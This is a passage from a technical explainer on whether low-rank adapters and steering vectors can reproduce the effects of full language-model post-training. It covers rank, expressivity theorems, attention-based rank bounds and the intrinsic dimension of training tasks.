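# Can small adapters reproduce full post-training? Low-rank updates, steering vectors and the limits of expressivity

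## What post-training changes, and how small an intervention can be

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text. A pretrained model continues documents fluently but answers questions and follows instructions inconsistently. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves, whether by imitation, preferences or reward.

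Post-training is the smaller part of training a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days of pretraining on up to 1,024 GPUs and about 9 days of post-training, which included repeated runs to find good settings. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. The family's Instruct variant starts from a checkpoint that has already been through one round of imitation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists its further training data as about 2.2 million demonstrations, 260,000 pairs of ranked answers and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

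Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model during post-training. An adapter is a much smaller set of trained numbers that changes the model's behaviour while the model's weights stay frozen. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, takes 350 GB to store, while an adapter for it can take 35 MB. It is harder to establish how much of the effect of full fine-tuning such an adapter can reproduce.

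### Weight matrices and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer applies linear maps to the stream to get its input, computes a result and adds it back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus all layer outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into scores for the next token.

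The linear maps are the weight matrices, which contain almost all of a model's parameters. Each layer in Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, has seven large matrices. Four are in attention, which moves information between token positions, and three are in the MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

Post-training changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the weight update. The rank of $\Delta W$ is its number of linearly independent rows. A rank-1 matrix is one column vector times one row vector. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), where the second row is twice the first. Singular value decomposition (SVD) decomposes any matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, ordered by size. These sizes are the matrix's singular values.

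### How developers post-train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. The developer collects prompts $x$ with demonstration answers $y$, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to predict each answer token by token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token given everything before it. Every token of the demonstration counts equally, including those that only reflect its author's style.

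Preference training uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person or another model marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score well under it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model as it was before this training as the reference.

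Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced RLVR as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning, and Olmo 3 Think follows the same order. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before the rescaling that most versions apply. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Recipes are still changing; for example, *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026)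 also starts RLVR from models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model grades the smaller one's own answers token by token.

### LoRA and steering vectors

The standard adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and train two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

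The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, which the developer chooses, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its scale. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. After training, the developer can add the scaled product to $W$ once and run the model at its original speed. If $r$ is as large as the matrix allows, $BA$ can equal any update. Applying LoRA to every matrix then gives about the same expressivity as full fine-tuning, meaning that it can represent about the same set of functions.

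A steering vector leaves the matrices alone and acts on the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at the end of layer $\ell$, the intervention is

$$h_\ell \;\to\; h_\ell + s_\ell,$$

with the same $s_\ell$ for every token and every prompt. Researchers often compute the vector without any training. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the usual recipe: run the model on contrasting prompts, say "Love" and "Hate", take the difference between the activations and add it back in during generation. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, instead train one vector per layer by reinforcement learning.

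Rank-1 LoRA and steering vectors are closely related. When $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so for an input $x$ the LoRA update adds $b$ multiplied by the number $a \cdot x$ (up to the constant scale). A steering vector also adds a fixed direction, but the amount it adds doesn't depend on the input.

A rank-1 update to a matrix takes one number per input and one per output. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, that is 8,192 numbers, or one for every 2,048 entries. The size of a rank-1 adapter for a whole model is the sum of these counts over its matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3: 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, an MLP of width 14,336, and key and value matrices with only 1,024 outputs each.

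- The query and output matrices take 8,192 numbers each, and the key and value matrices 5,120 each.
- The three MLP matrices take 18,432 each.
- That makes 81,920 per layer and 2.62 million over 32 layers. The unembedding, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, adds another 0.13 million.

The total of 2.75 million rounds to the 3 million given in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers LoRA training as a service.

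| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | Trained numbers | Relative to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every matrix | about 2.75 million | 1 in 2,900 |
| A steering vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 1 in 61,000 |
| A steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 1 in 2 million |

### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

Papers on this subject often call post-training "low-dimensional" or "low-rank", but these terms can refer to at least four different properties. The adapter may have few trained numbers. The weight update may have low matrix rank. The update may be sparse, meaning that most individual weights keep their old values. Or training may follow only a few directions through the space of all possible weights, so that extrapolating from early checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) roughly predicts later ones.

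None of these implies the others. For example, an artificial update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could add the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This update is extremely sparse because it changes only one entry in 4,096, yet it has full rank. Adding a matrix filled with ones would instead change every entry, but that update has rank 1.

| Update | Trained numbers | Rank | Entries changed | Directions in the path |
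|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained multiple of the identity | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |
| A trained multiple of the all-ones matrix | 1 | 1 | all 16.8 million | 1 |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 8,192 | 1 | up to all | possibly many |
| Full fine-tuning that happens to move in a straight line towards a random matrix | 16.8 million | 4,096 | all | 1 |

In real models, an update can also be small in the number of weights it changes but nearly as large as possible in rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek Math 7B, which its developers trained with GRPO, 68.5% of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to $10^{-5}$ as no change. Yet the update matrices had on average 99.4% of the highest possible rank.

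The term "rank-1" is easy to misread because two papers with similar-sounding conclusions apply it to different objects. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, decompose the weight update itself. They find that its largest rank-1 component, rescaled to the size of the whole update, preserves nearly all of the reasoning gain. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that component is 8,192 numbers. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, decompose the series of updates saved during training. They flatten each update into a row, stack the rows, and approximate the stack by a single direction with one coefficient per step. For the same matrix, that direction has 16.8 million entries, and when folded back into a matrix it can have any rank up to 4,096. Their finding concerns how predictable training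 is, as does *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which forecasts later weights and outputs from earlier checkpoints. Neither result by itself shows that a small adapter would be enough.

Cai and colleagues also do not contradict Mukherjee and colleagues. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, however small, so an update can have full rank even when one part of it provides most of the benefit.

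It is also unclear how much the low rank in LoRA matters in itself. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for the company's training service, plays down its importance and treats LoRA as something like a computationally efficient random projection of the weights. On that view, LoRA's effect depends on the number of trained parameters, and the matrix form is a convenience.

### What counts as reproducing full fine-tuning

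An equal benchmark score is the weakest standard for reproducing full post-training, and the one most papers report. Two models that each solve 70 of 100 problems may have only 40 solved problems in common. Models that score equally on one benchmark may also score differently on another. Sinii and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their steering vectors scored 6.13 points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K but 5.95 points above it on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

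A stricter standard asks for the same output distribution: given a prompt, the adapted model should produce every possible answer about as often as the fully fine-tuned one. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{full}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{adapter}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{full}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{adapter}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A model can match another's accuracy and still have a large divergence from it, for instance because it reasons at twice the length or in a different style.

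Even a divergence of zero covers only the prompts someone measured. The strictest standard is the same behaviour on untested inputs, including old skills that training may have damaged and unusual requests that no benchmark contains. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for this, such as differences in the weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) find that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular value structure. This is a reason to suspect that behaviour differs somewhere, but not proof, because models with different weights can behave identically. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

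For scores, a convenient summary is the recovered gain:

$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{\text{adapter score} - \text{base score}}{\text{full fine-tuning score} - \text{base score}}.$$

In the GSM8K experiment, the base model scored 1.08%, full fine-tuning 76.49% and the steering vectors 70.36%. The steering vectors therefore recovered 69.28 of the 75.41 points gained by full fine-tuning, or 92%. On MATH, the same calculation gives 137% because the steering vectors did better than full fine-tuning.

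The ratio depends heavily on its denominator, the gain from full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 66.03% before further training. Full fine-tuning raised this to 87.22%, and a rank-4 LoRA reached 85.41%, which is 91% of the gain. A shortfall of 1.81 points here therefore looks almost the same on this measure as the 6.13-point shortfall on the base model. Part of the base model's 75-point gain is also probably formatting. The experiment gave credit only for correct answers inside a "boxed" marker, a convention that a raw pretrained model may not follow, so the starting score of 1.08% may understate what the model could do.

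Some papers instead report relative accuracy, the adapter's score divided by the full fine-tuning score, as Cai and colleagues do for their rank-1 results. This measure makes adapters look better. For the instruction-tuned Llama, an adapter that did nothing would have a relative accuracy of 76% and a recovered gain of zero.

### Adapters that exist and adapters that training finds

An adapter is expressive enough to produce a behaviour if some setting of its parameters does so, which can sometimes be proved or ruled out mathematically. Even if such a setting exists, whether training finds it depends on the starting point, the loss, the data and the optimiser.

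A LoRA adapter can fail to learn an update that it is able to express. LoRA adds the product $BA$, times a constant, to a frozen weight matrix. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix, then, leaving out the constant, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. When both matrices start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither matrix ever changes, although the adapter can still express the same updates. Hu and colleagues avoid this by starting $A$ at random values and only $B$ at zero.

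Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Thinking Machines found that in some settings large training batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank does not close the gap. If limited expressivity were the cause, a higher rank would narrow the gap, so the company attributes it to how a product of two matrices behaves during training.

The training signal also matters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with only 13 trained parameters reached 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, but 83% with SFT. Parameter values that score 91% were evidently available in both cases. SFT may not have been searching for them, because its loss measures how closely the model matches the demonstrations, not whether the final answer is correct.

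## How much rank is needed to turn one model into another

If a developer already has a fully fine-tuned model and wants a LoRA adapter that turns the base model into it, the required rank depends only on expressivity, because the target no longer has to be learned.

For a single weight matrix, the best rank-$r$ approximation to $\Delta W$ keeps its $r$ largest components and drops the rest, by a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. The largest error this leaves on any input of length 1 is the next singular value, $\sigma_{r+1}$. *PHLoRA* (2025) applies this directly by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, taking the SVD of each difference, and storing the top components as a LoRA adapter. This needs both checkpoints but no training data.

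By this rule, an adapter must have the same rank as $\Delta W$ to reproduce one matrix exactly. But in a network with many layers, an adapter in one layer can make up for missing rank in another. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, work out how much this reduces the rank each adapter needs.

### Ranks add across layers

Zeng and Lee start with a network that has no nonlinearities. The frozen model multiplies its input by $L$ matrices in turn, $W_1$ to $W_L$, each of size $D \times D$. The target is a single matrix $\overline{W}$. Every layer gets its own adapter $\Delta W_l$ of rank at most $R$. If $E = \overline{W} - W_L\cdots W_1$ is the difference between target and frozen model, then the smallest achievable error is

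$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W_l)\le R}\Big\|(W_L+\Delta W_L)\cdots(W_1+\Delta W_1)-\overline{W}\Big\|_2=\sigma_{RL+1}(E).$$

$L$ adapters of rank $R$ can match the target model as closely as one adapter of rank $RL$, and the match is exact once $RL$ reaches the rank of $E$.

Two layers are enough to see why. Multiplying out gives

$$(W_2+\Delta W_2)(W_1+\Delta W_1)-W_2W_1 = W_2\,\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2\,(W_1+\Delta W_1).$$

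Each term on the right contains one adapter as a factor. Multiplying a matrix by other matrices cannot raise its rank, so each term has rank at most $R$ and the sum has rank at most $2R$. With $L$ layers there are $L$ such terms, so the total change has rank at most $RL$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no change of that rank can be closer to $E$ than $\sigma_{RL+1}$.

Zeng and Lee show that some adapters do get that close by taking the best rank-$RL$ approximation to $E$, cutting it into $L$ pieces of rank $R$, and assigning one piece to each layer. In the two-layer case, with pieces $E_1$ and $E_2$, the adapters are $\Delta W_1 = W_2^{-1}E_1$ and $\Delta W_2 = E_2(W_1+\Delta W_1)^{-1}$. To ensure that these inverses exist, the lemma assumes that the frozen matrices are invertible, along with certain sums of the frozen product and parts of $E$. Matrices with random entries satisfy this with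 probability 1.

Take a frozen network of width 64 with 8 layers, and a target whose difference from it has full rank, 64.

| Rank per layer | Components of $E$ matched | Worst-case error left | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $\sigma_9$ | 1,024 |
| 4 | 32 | $\sigma_{33}$ | 4,096 |
| 8 | 64 | 0 | 8,192 |

How closely a low-rank adapter can match a weight change depends on the singular values of that change. If each is half the one before, the best rank-1 adapter leaves half the worst-case error of using no adapter, and the best rank-8 adapter leaves 1/256 of it. If all 64 singular values are equal, no adapter of rank below 64 reduces the worst-case error.

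### From linear maps to ReLU networks

Real networks have a nonlinearity between layers. Zeng and Lee study networks with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the inputs are bounded, large enough biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) keep every unit positive, so ReLU has no effect. Zeng and Lee use such biases in every layer of a group except the last. The group then acts as a single linear map, to which the lemma applies, followed by one ReLU that corresponds to the target's ReLU.

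For a target with several layers, Zeng and Lee divide the frozen layers into equal groups, one for each target layer. If both networks have random weights and the depths divide evenly, an exact match is possible with probability 1 whenever

$$R \;\ge\; \text{width}\times\frac{\text{target depth}}{\text{frozen depth}}.$$

Rank-16 adapters can therefore turn a frozen network of width 64 and depth 8 into any typical two-layer network of the same width. For lower ranks, another theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the expected error, and this bound shrinks as the singular values that the adapters cannot cover get smaller.

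The construction requires retraining the biases as well as adding the adapters, but many current language models have few biases or none, as with Llama 3's weight matrices. The construction also makes almost no use of what the frozen network has learned, because it only needs the frozen layers' matrices to be invertible, and random ones work just as well. The rank threshold is below the full width only when the target is shallower than the frozen model. A base model and its post-trained version have the same depth, so for them the threshold is the full width.

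Zeng and Lee also prove that the location of the trained parameters matters, not just their number. Retraining every layer of a random ReLU network except the first involves far more parameters than LoRA needs, yet with probability 1 no setting of those layers matches even a one-layer target. The frozen first layer maps some different inputs to the same output, and later layers cannot recover the difference. LoRA avoids this because it can change every layer a little.

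Small experiments agree with the threshold but show that it isn't tight. For a four-layer frozen network and a two-layer target, both of width 16, the formula gives rank 8, and at that rank the constructed adapters bring the error close to zero. Below rank 8, adapters trained by gradient descent did better than the constructed ones. Zeng and Lee suspect that their construction wastes rank by matching the target's intermediate outputs, when only the final output counts. At high rank, the constructed adapters reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$, while training stalled at about $10^{-4}$ because the optimiser failed to find the better adapters that existed.

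### The transformer theorem

For transformers, Zeng and Lee consider a frozen model and a target of the same depth and width. An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors to decide how much each token contributes, then mixes the tokens' value vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The comparison depends on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_K^\top W_Q$, and the head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through $W_O W_V$. Each pair therefore acts as a two-layer linear network, so by the lemma with $L = 2$, adapters of rank $D/2$ (rounded up) on both matrices can turn their product into any typical $D \times D$ target.

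Most of the feed-forward matrices can stay frozen. In each block, the value and output adapters compensate for the mismatch in the first feed-forward matrix, and the next block's attention adapters compensate for the mismatch in the second. The last feed-forward matrix and the model's output matrix do need their own adapters, because no attention layer follows them. With these adapters, the model matches the target exactly on every input.

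The theorem's transformer differs from a real one in several ways:

- It has no skip connections, so there is no residual stream. The proof lets the adapted model's internal vectors be a linearly transformed version of the target's, with the next layer undoing the transformation. A residual stream would carry older vectors forward untransformed, and the corrections would not generally cancel. Zeng and Lee say only that they leave skip connections out to make the analysis feasible.
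- Every matrix is $D \times D$ and invertible, including those of individual heads. In real models a head's matrices are much narrower than the residual stream, and the feed-forward matrices are wider.
- There are no normalisation layers, and the feed-forward biases have to be retrained.

The theorem shows that rank $D/2$ is sufficient under these assumptions, not that it is necessary. Zeng and Lee leave the error at lower ranks to future work. In their tests on transformers of width 16 with one or two blocks, trained adapters again beat the construction at small ranks. But the trained adapters improved little as the rank rose, although an exact solution exists at rank 8.

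### What the thresholds cost in trained numbers

An adapter whose rank is half the embedding size has half the maximum rank of the square matrix it adapts, but just as many numbers to train. For a $D \times D$ matrix, an adapter of rank $D/2$ consists of a $D \times D/2$ matrix and a $D/2 \times D$ matrix, which together hold $D^2$ numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean rank 2,048 and 16.8 million trained numbers for each square matrix, compared with 8,192 at rank 1.

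| Setting | Sufficient rank for a typical target | Trained numbers in the adapters | Numbers in what they match | Lower rank ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $L$ layers, one-matrix target | $D/L$ | $2D^2$ | $D^2$ | Yes |
| ReLU, $L$ layers, target of depth $\bar L$ | $D\bar L/L$ | $2D^2\bar L$ | $D^2\bar L$ | No |
| Transformer, per adapted matrix | $D/2$ | $D^2$ | $D^2$ | No |

(The ReLU row leaves out biases.)

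Zeng and Lee reasonably take the factor of 2 in the ReLU case as a sign of LoRA's efficiency, since an adapter with low rank in each of many layers needs at most twice the minimum possible number of trained parameters. An adapter that depends smoothly on $p$ trained numbers can reach at most a $p$-dimensional set of models, and arbitrary $D \times D$ matrices form a $D^2$-dimensional set, so covering them all takes at least $D^2$ numbers. But this also means that LoRA gives no compression here, and in the ReLU case the adapters take twice as much space to store as the target.

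The number of parameters an adapter stores slightly overstates its degrees of freedom. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the $m \times n$ matrices of rank $r$ form a set of dimension $r(m+n-r)$, which is less than the $r(m+n)$ numbers in $B$ and $A$, because inserting an invertible $r \times r$ matrix and its inverse between $B$ and $A$ leaves their product unchanged. For a $D \times D$ matrix at rank $D/2$, the dimension is $\tfrac34 D^2$, while $B$ and $A$ contain $D^2$ numbers. A quarter of those numbers are redundant, but the developer still has to train and store them. The only reduction in trained parameters in the transformer theorem therefore comes from keeping the feed-forward matrices frozen.

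The thresholds have to cover any target model, including one with random weights that shares nothing with the base model. They therefore don't explain why adapters with a few million parameters, or even 13, do well in post-training. Adapters that small can only work if the targets of post-training are special in some way.

### Nearby targets

Post-trained models are a special case, most obviously because they lie close to the base model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) measures how far released models moved at each stage of training, relative to the size of their weights. DPO stages moved them by 0.01% to 0.1%, SFT stages by about 10%, and a stretch of pretraining by about 33%. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the directions of the weights, treated as one long vector. The cosine between base and instruct versions was at least 0.99 for all seven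 pairs tested, but between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialist models with much longer further training. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a change of about 14% if the two vectors have equal length.

But a small update can still have high rank. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) finds that the changes in each transformer block are below 5% of the block's size in six of eight model families. Yet post-training left only 2 of 339 weight tensors untouched in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) computes the rank of the updates in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. Apart from Gemma's token embeddings, every update had full or very nearly full rank. The thresholds in Zeng and Lee depend on the rank of the difference between the models, which stays close to its maximum, so the small size of the update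 barely lowers the adapter rank needed for an exact match.

For an approximate match, the closer the base model is to the target, the smaller every term in the error bound. I would be careful with the simplest form of this argument, though, because the base model with no adapter is also close to the target and recovers none of the gain from post-training. The important quantity is how fast the error falls from that starting point as the rank rises. In the linear lemma, the error falls from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{RL+1}$, and multiplying the whole difference between the models by 0.001 doesn't change their ratio.

 

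Whether singular values fall fast enough in practice has to be tested empirically. Cai and colleagues found that one rank-1 component preserves nearly all of the reasoning gain, which suggests that the values sometimes do fall fast enough, or that the remaining components hardly affect the task. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the error from restricting the rank depends on the task and has no universal bound. Evidence from most downstream tasks suggests that this error falls rapidly as rank increases, but there is still no formal account of when this happens.

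A concentrated spectrum in an update also does not prove that fine-tuning made a simple change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix's size is spread over its components, as a fraction of its maximum possible value. A real SFT update scored 0.080, far below the 0.336 of random noise, but the difference between two unrelated models scored 0.077.

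Zeng and Lee offer more direct evidence that the starting point matters. They trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million weights, and on a copy with random weights. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rank 2 gave 86.1% accuracy on the pretrained model and 52.3% on the random one. Raising the rank to 6 improved the random model only to 54.4%. Because the adapters were trained, some of the gap may come from optimisation rather than expressivity.

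They also report that RoBERTa-large with rank 2 beat RoBERTa-base with rank 6 on seven of eight tasks, which they take as support for the prediction that larger models need less rank. The difference is less striking when measured in trained parameters. RoBERTa-large has twice as many layers and is a third wider, so its rank-2 adapter is only about 11% smaller than the base model's rank-6 adapter.

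### Weighting the update by what the task uses

Singular values of $\Delta W$ treat all inputs as equally likely, and a task may use only some of them. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, builds this into a theory of attention. The theory concerns one attention head whose query matrix receives an update $M$ of rank at most $r$. The target is the same head with a known update $\Delta_*$ of any rank. For an input $u$ from the task, $p_*$ and $p_M$ are the attention probabilities that the two heads assign to the available tokens. The best possible error at rank $r$ is

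$$\mathcal{E}_r=\inf_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_u\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_*(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,p_M(\cdot\mid u)\big).$$

An error in the update matters only if it changes the attention scores relative to one another. If $h$ is the vector entering the query matrix and $K$ holds the keys, replacing $\Delta_*$ by $M$ changes the scores by $\beta K(M-\Delta_*)h$, where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The error has no effect if it acts only on directions that $h$ never contains, or if its output is orthogonal to every key. It also has no effect if it raises every score equally, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the output of softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities.

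Conangla Planes summarises the task in two matrices. $\Sigma$ is the average of $hh^\top$ and records which query directions occur. $G$ is an average over the keys and records which update directions change the scores once their common shift is removed. The relevant singular values are those of the weighted update:

$$D_*=G^{1/2}\,\Delta_*\,\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

Let $T_r$ be the sum of the squares of all but the $r$ largest of them. This sum equals the average squared score error left after the best rank-$r$ update.

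Suppose an update to an attention head has two components, of sizes 10 and 1, and the task's inputs never contain the larger component's input direction. A plain rank-1 SVD, as in *PHLoRA*, keeps the larger component, which has no effect on this task, and drops the smaller one, so the head attends exactly as it does in the base model. When the update is weighted by the task's inputs, it has only one nonzero singular value, so rank 1 is enough for a perfect match. Raw singular values can therefore overstate the rank a task needs, and truncating by them can keep the wrong components.

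The main theorem converts $T_r$ into bounds on the attention error:

$$\frac{a}{2e^2(1+\Lambda\sqrt{\kappa})}\,\min\{T_r,\sqrt{T_r}\}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_r\;\le\;\min\Big\{\frac{T_r}{4},\sqrt{2T_r}\Big\}.$$

Here the target's attention probabilities are all at least $a$, $\Lambda$ limits how far the keys in one context can exceed their average, and $\kappa$ limits how much of the query activity comes from rare, extreme inputs. Truncating the SVD of $D_*$ at rank $r$ and undoing the weighting gives an update that satisfies the upper bound. The lower bound applies to every update of that rank, however it is found. The theorem assumes that keys and queries vary independently, which is false in ordinary self-attention because both come from the same text. A second version replaces the independence assumption with further constants.

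### How wide the bounds are

The two bounds have the same form but can be far apart. With $a = 0.01$, $\Lambda = 5$ and $\kappa = 3$, Conangla Planes calculates a worst-case ratio of about 20,000 between them. If the upper bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1, the lower bound might exclude only errors below 0.000005. Long prompts widen the gap. With 10,000 visible tokens, at least one has an attention probability of 0.0001 or less, which raises the ratio to about 2 million. The upper bound doesn't depend on these constants, so the theory is more useful for showing that a rank is enough than for showing that it is too low.

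Conangla Planes gives two ways to tighten the result. The first is restricted to updates whose score errors stay within a fixed range, and weights each token by the target's attention. If score errors differ by at most 1 across tokens, the upper and lower constants are within a factor of 2 of each other; at a range of 5, the factor is about 35. Because of the restriction, the lower bound no longer covers all updates of the given rank. The second uses only the tokens that receive most of the attention, and gives a lower bound for all updates but no upper bound.

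Softmax can also reduce the rank needed, because very different scores can produce almost the same attention. With two tokens, scores of 10 and 0 put 99.995% of the attention on the first token, and scores of 20 and 0 put practically all of it there. An adapter can therefore approximate the target attention by making scores extreme instead of matching them. Conangla Planes constructs a family of targets where matching the scores exactly takes rank $k$, but rank $k-\lfloor k/3\rfloor$ comes arbitrarily close to the limiting attention pattern, and no lower rank does. For $k = 9$, that is rank 6. For a different family, the required rank falls to four sevenths of $k$. These are mathematical constructions, not models of language data, and it is unknown how often the required rank can be reduced this way for trained heads.

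### From matching attention to matching a model

All of these bounds apply only to the attention probabilities. They do not limit the error in the head's output, the model's answers or the task loss, because the value matrix and later layers can amplify, shrink or cancel a difference in attention. Conangla Planes has also not tested the constants on trained heads.

The theory is harder to apply to a real post-trained model because full fine-tuning also changes keys, values and earlier layers, so a query update of any rank may fail to reproduce the target's attention. Conangla Planes extends the bounds to simultaneous query and key adapters, whose ranks add just as in Zeng and Lee's lemma. But the best combined update may not split into a query part and a key part of the allowed ranks, and there is no general method for computing the extra error. Many models also use rotary position embeddings,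 which rotate queries and keys according to their distance in the text, so no single weighted matrix describes the head.

The theory can be used to estimate rank only once the target update is known. A developer who has trained a high-rank adapter can use the theory and a sample of task inputs to estimate how far that adapter would compress, but not to choose the rank for a future training run.

A task may also require far less than reproducing a target. Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, analyse a toy problem in which the loss depends only on the trace of an $n \times n$ matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. They prove that idealised gradient descent reaches zero loss at every rank, including rank 1, because a rank-1 matrix can have the required trace. However, for $n = 64$, the distance between the rank-1 and full-rank solutions is about eight times the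 size of the full-rank one. When the loss is instead the distance to a given matrix, they show that LoRA with a suitable starting point converges to Eckart and Young's optimum, where every missing component adds to the loss.

Post-training lies somewhere between these two cases, because its loss constrains the model's outputs on a finite set of examples and otherwise leaves the weights free. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the rank using the frozen model's activations on the training data, without using a target model.

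## How much an adapter must hold to fit the training signal

Very many settings of a large model's weights usually fit a given set of demonstrations or rewards. An adapter that only has to fit those demonstrations or rewards may therefore need far fewer trained parameters than one that must copy a particular fine-tuned model.

### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, estimated how few numbers are enough by confining training to a random slice of the weight space. For a network with $D$ weights that starts at $\theta_0$, they train only a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers:

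$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

$P$ is a random $D \times d$ matrix that stays fixed, and $z$ starts at zero. Researchers repeat the training with larger and larger $d$. The smallest $d$ that works is the measured intrinsic dimension of the task.

The toy example has 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat set of solutions with dimension 990. A random subspace of dimension 10 almost surely intersects this set, while one of dimension 9 almost surely misses it. In the experiment, solutions first appeared at $d = 10$.

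For real tasks, Li and colleagues counted a solution as one that reached 90% of the fully trained network's score. When they required the same score, the measured dimension could come close to $D$ if the fully trained network was well tuned, or drop sharply if the restriction happened to improve accuracy a little. Under the 90% rule, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained numbers to recognise handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by up to a factor of 24, the dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so it seems to depend mostly on the task.

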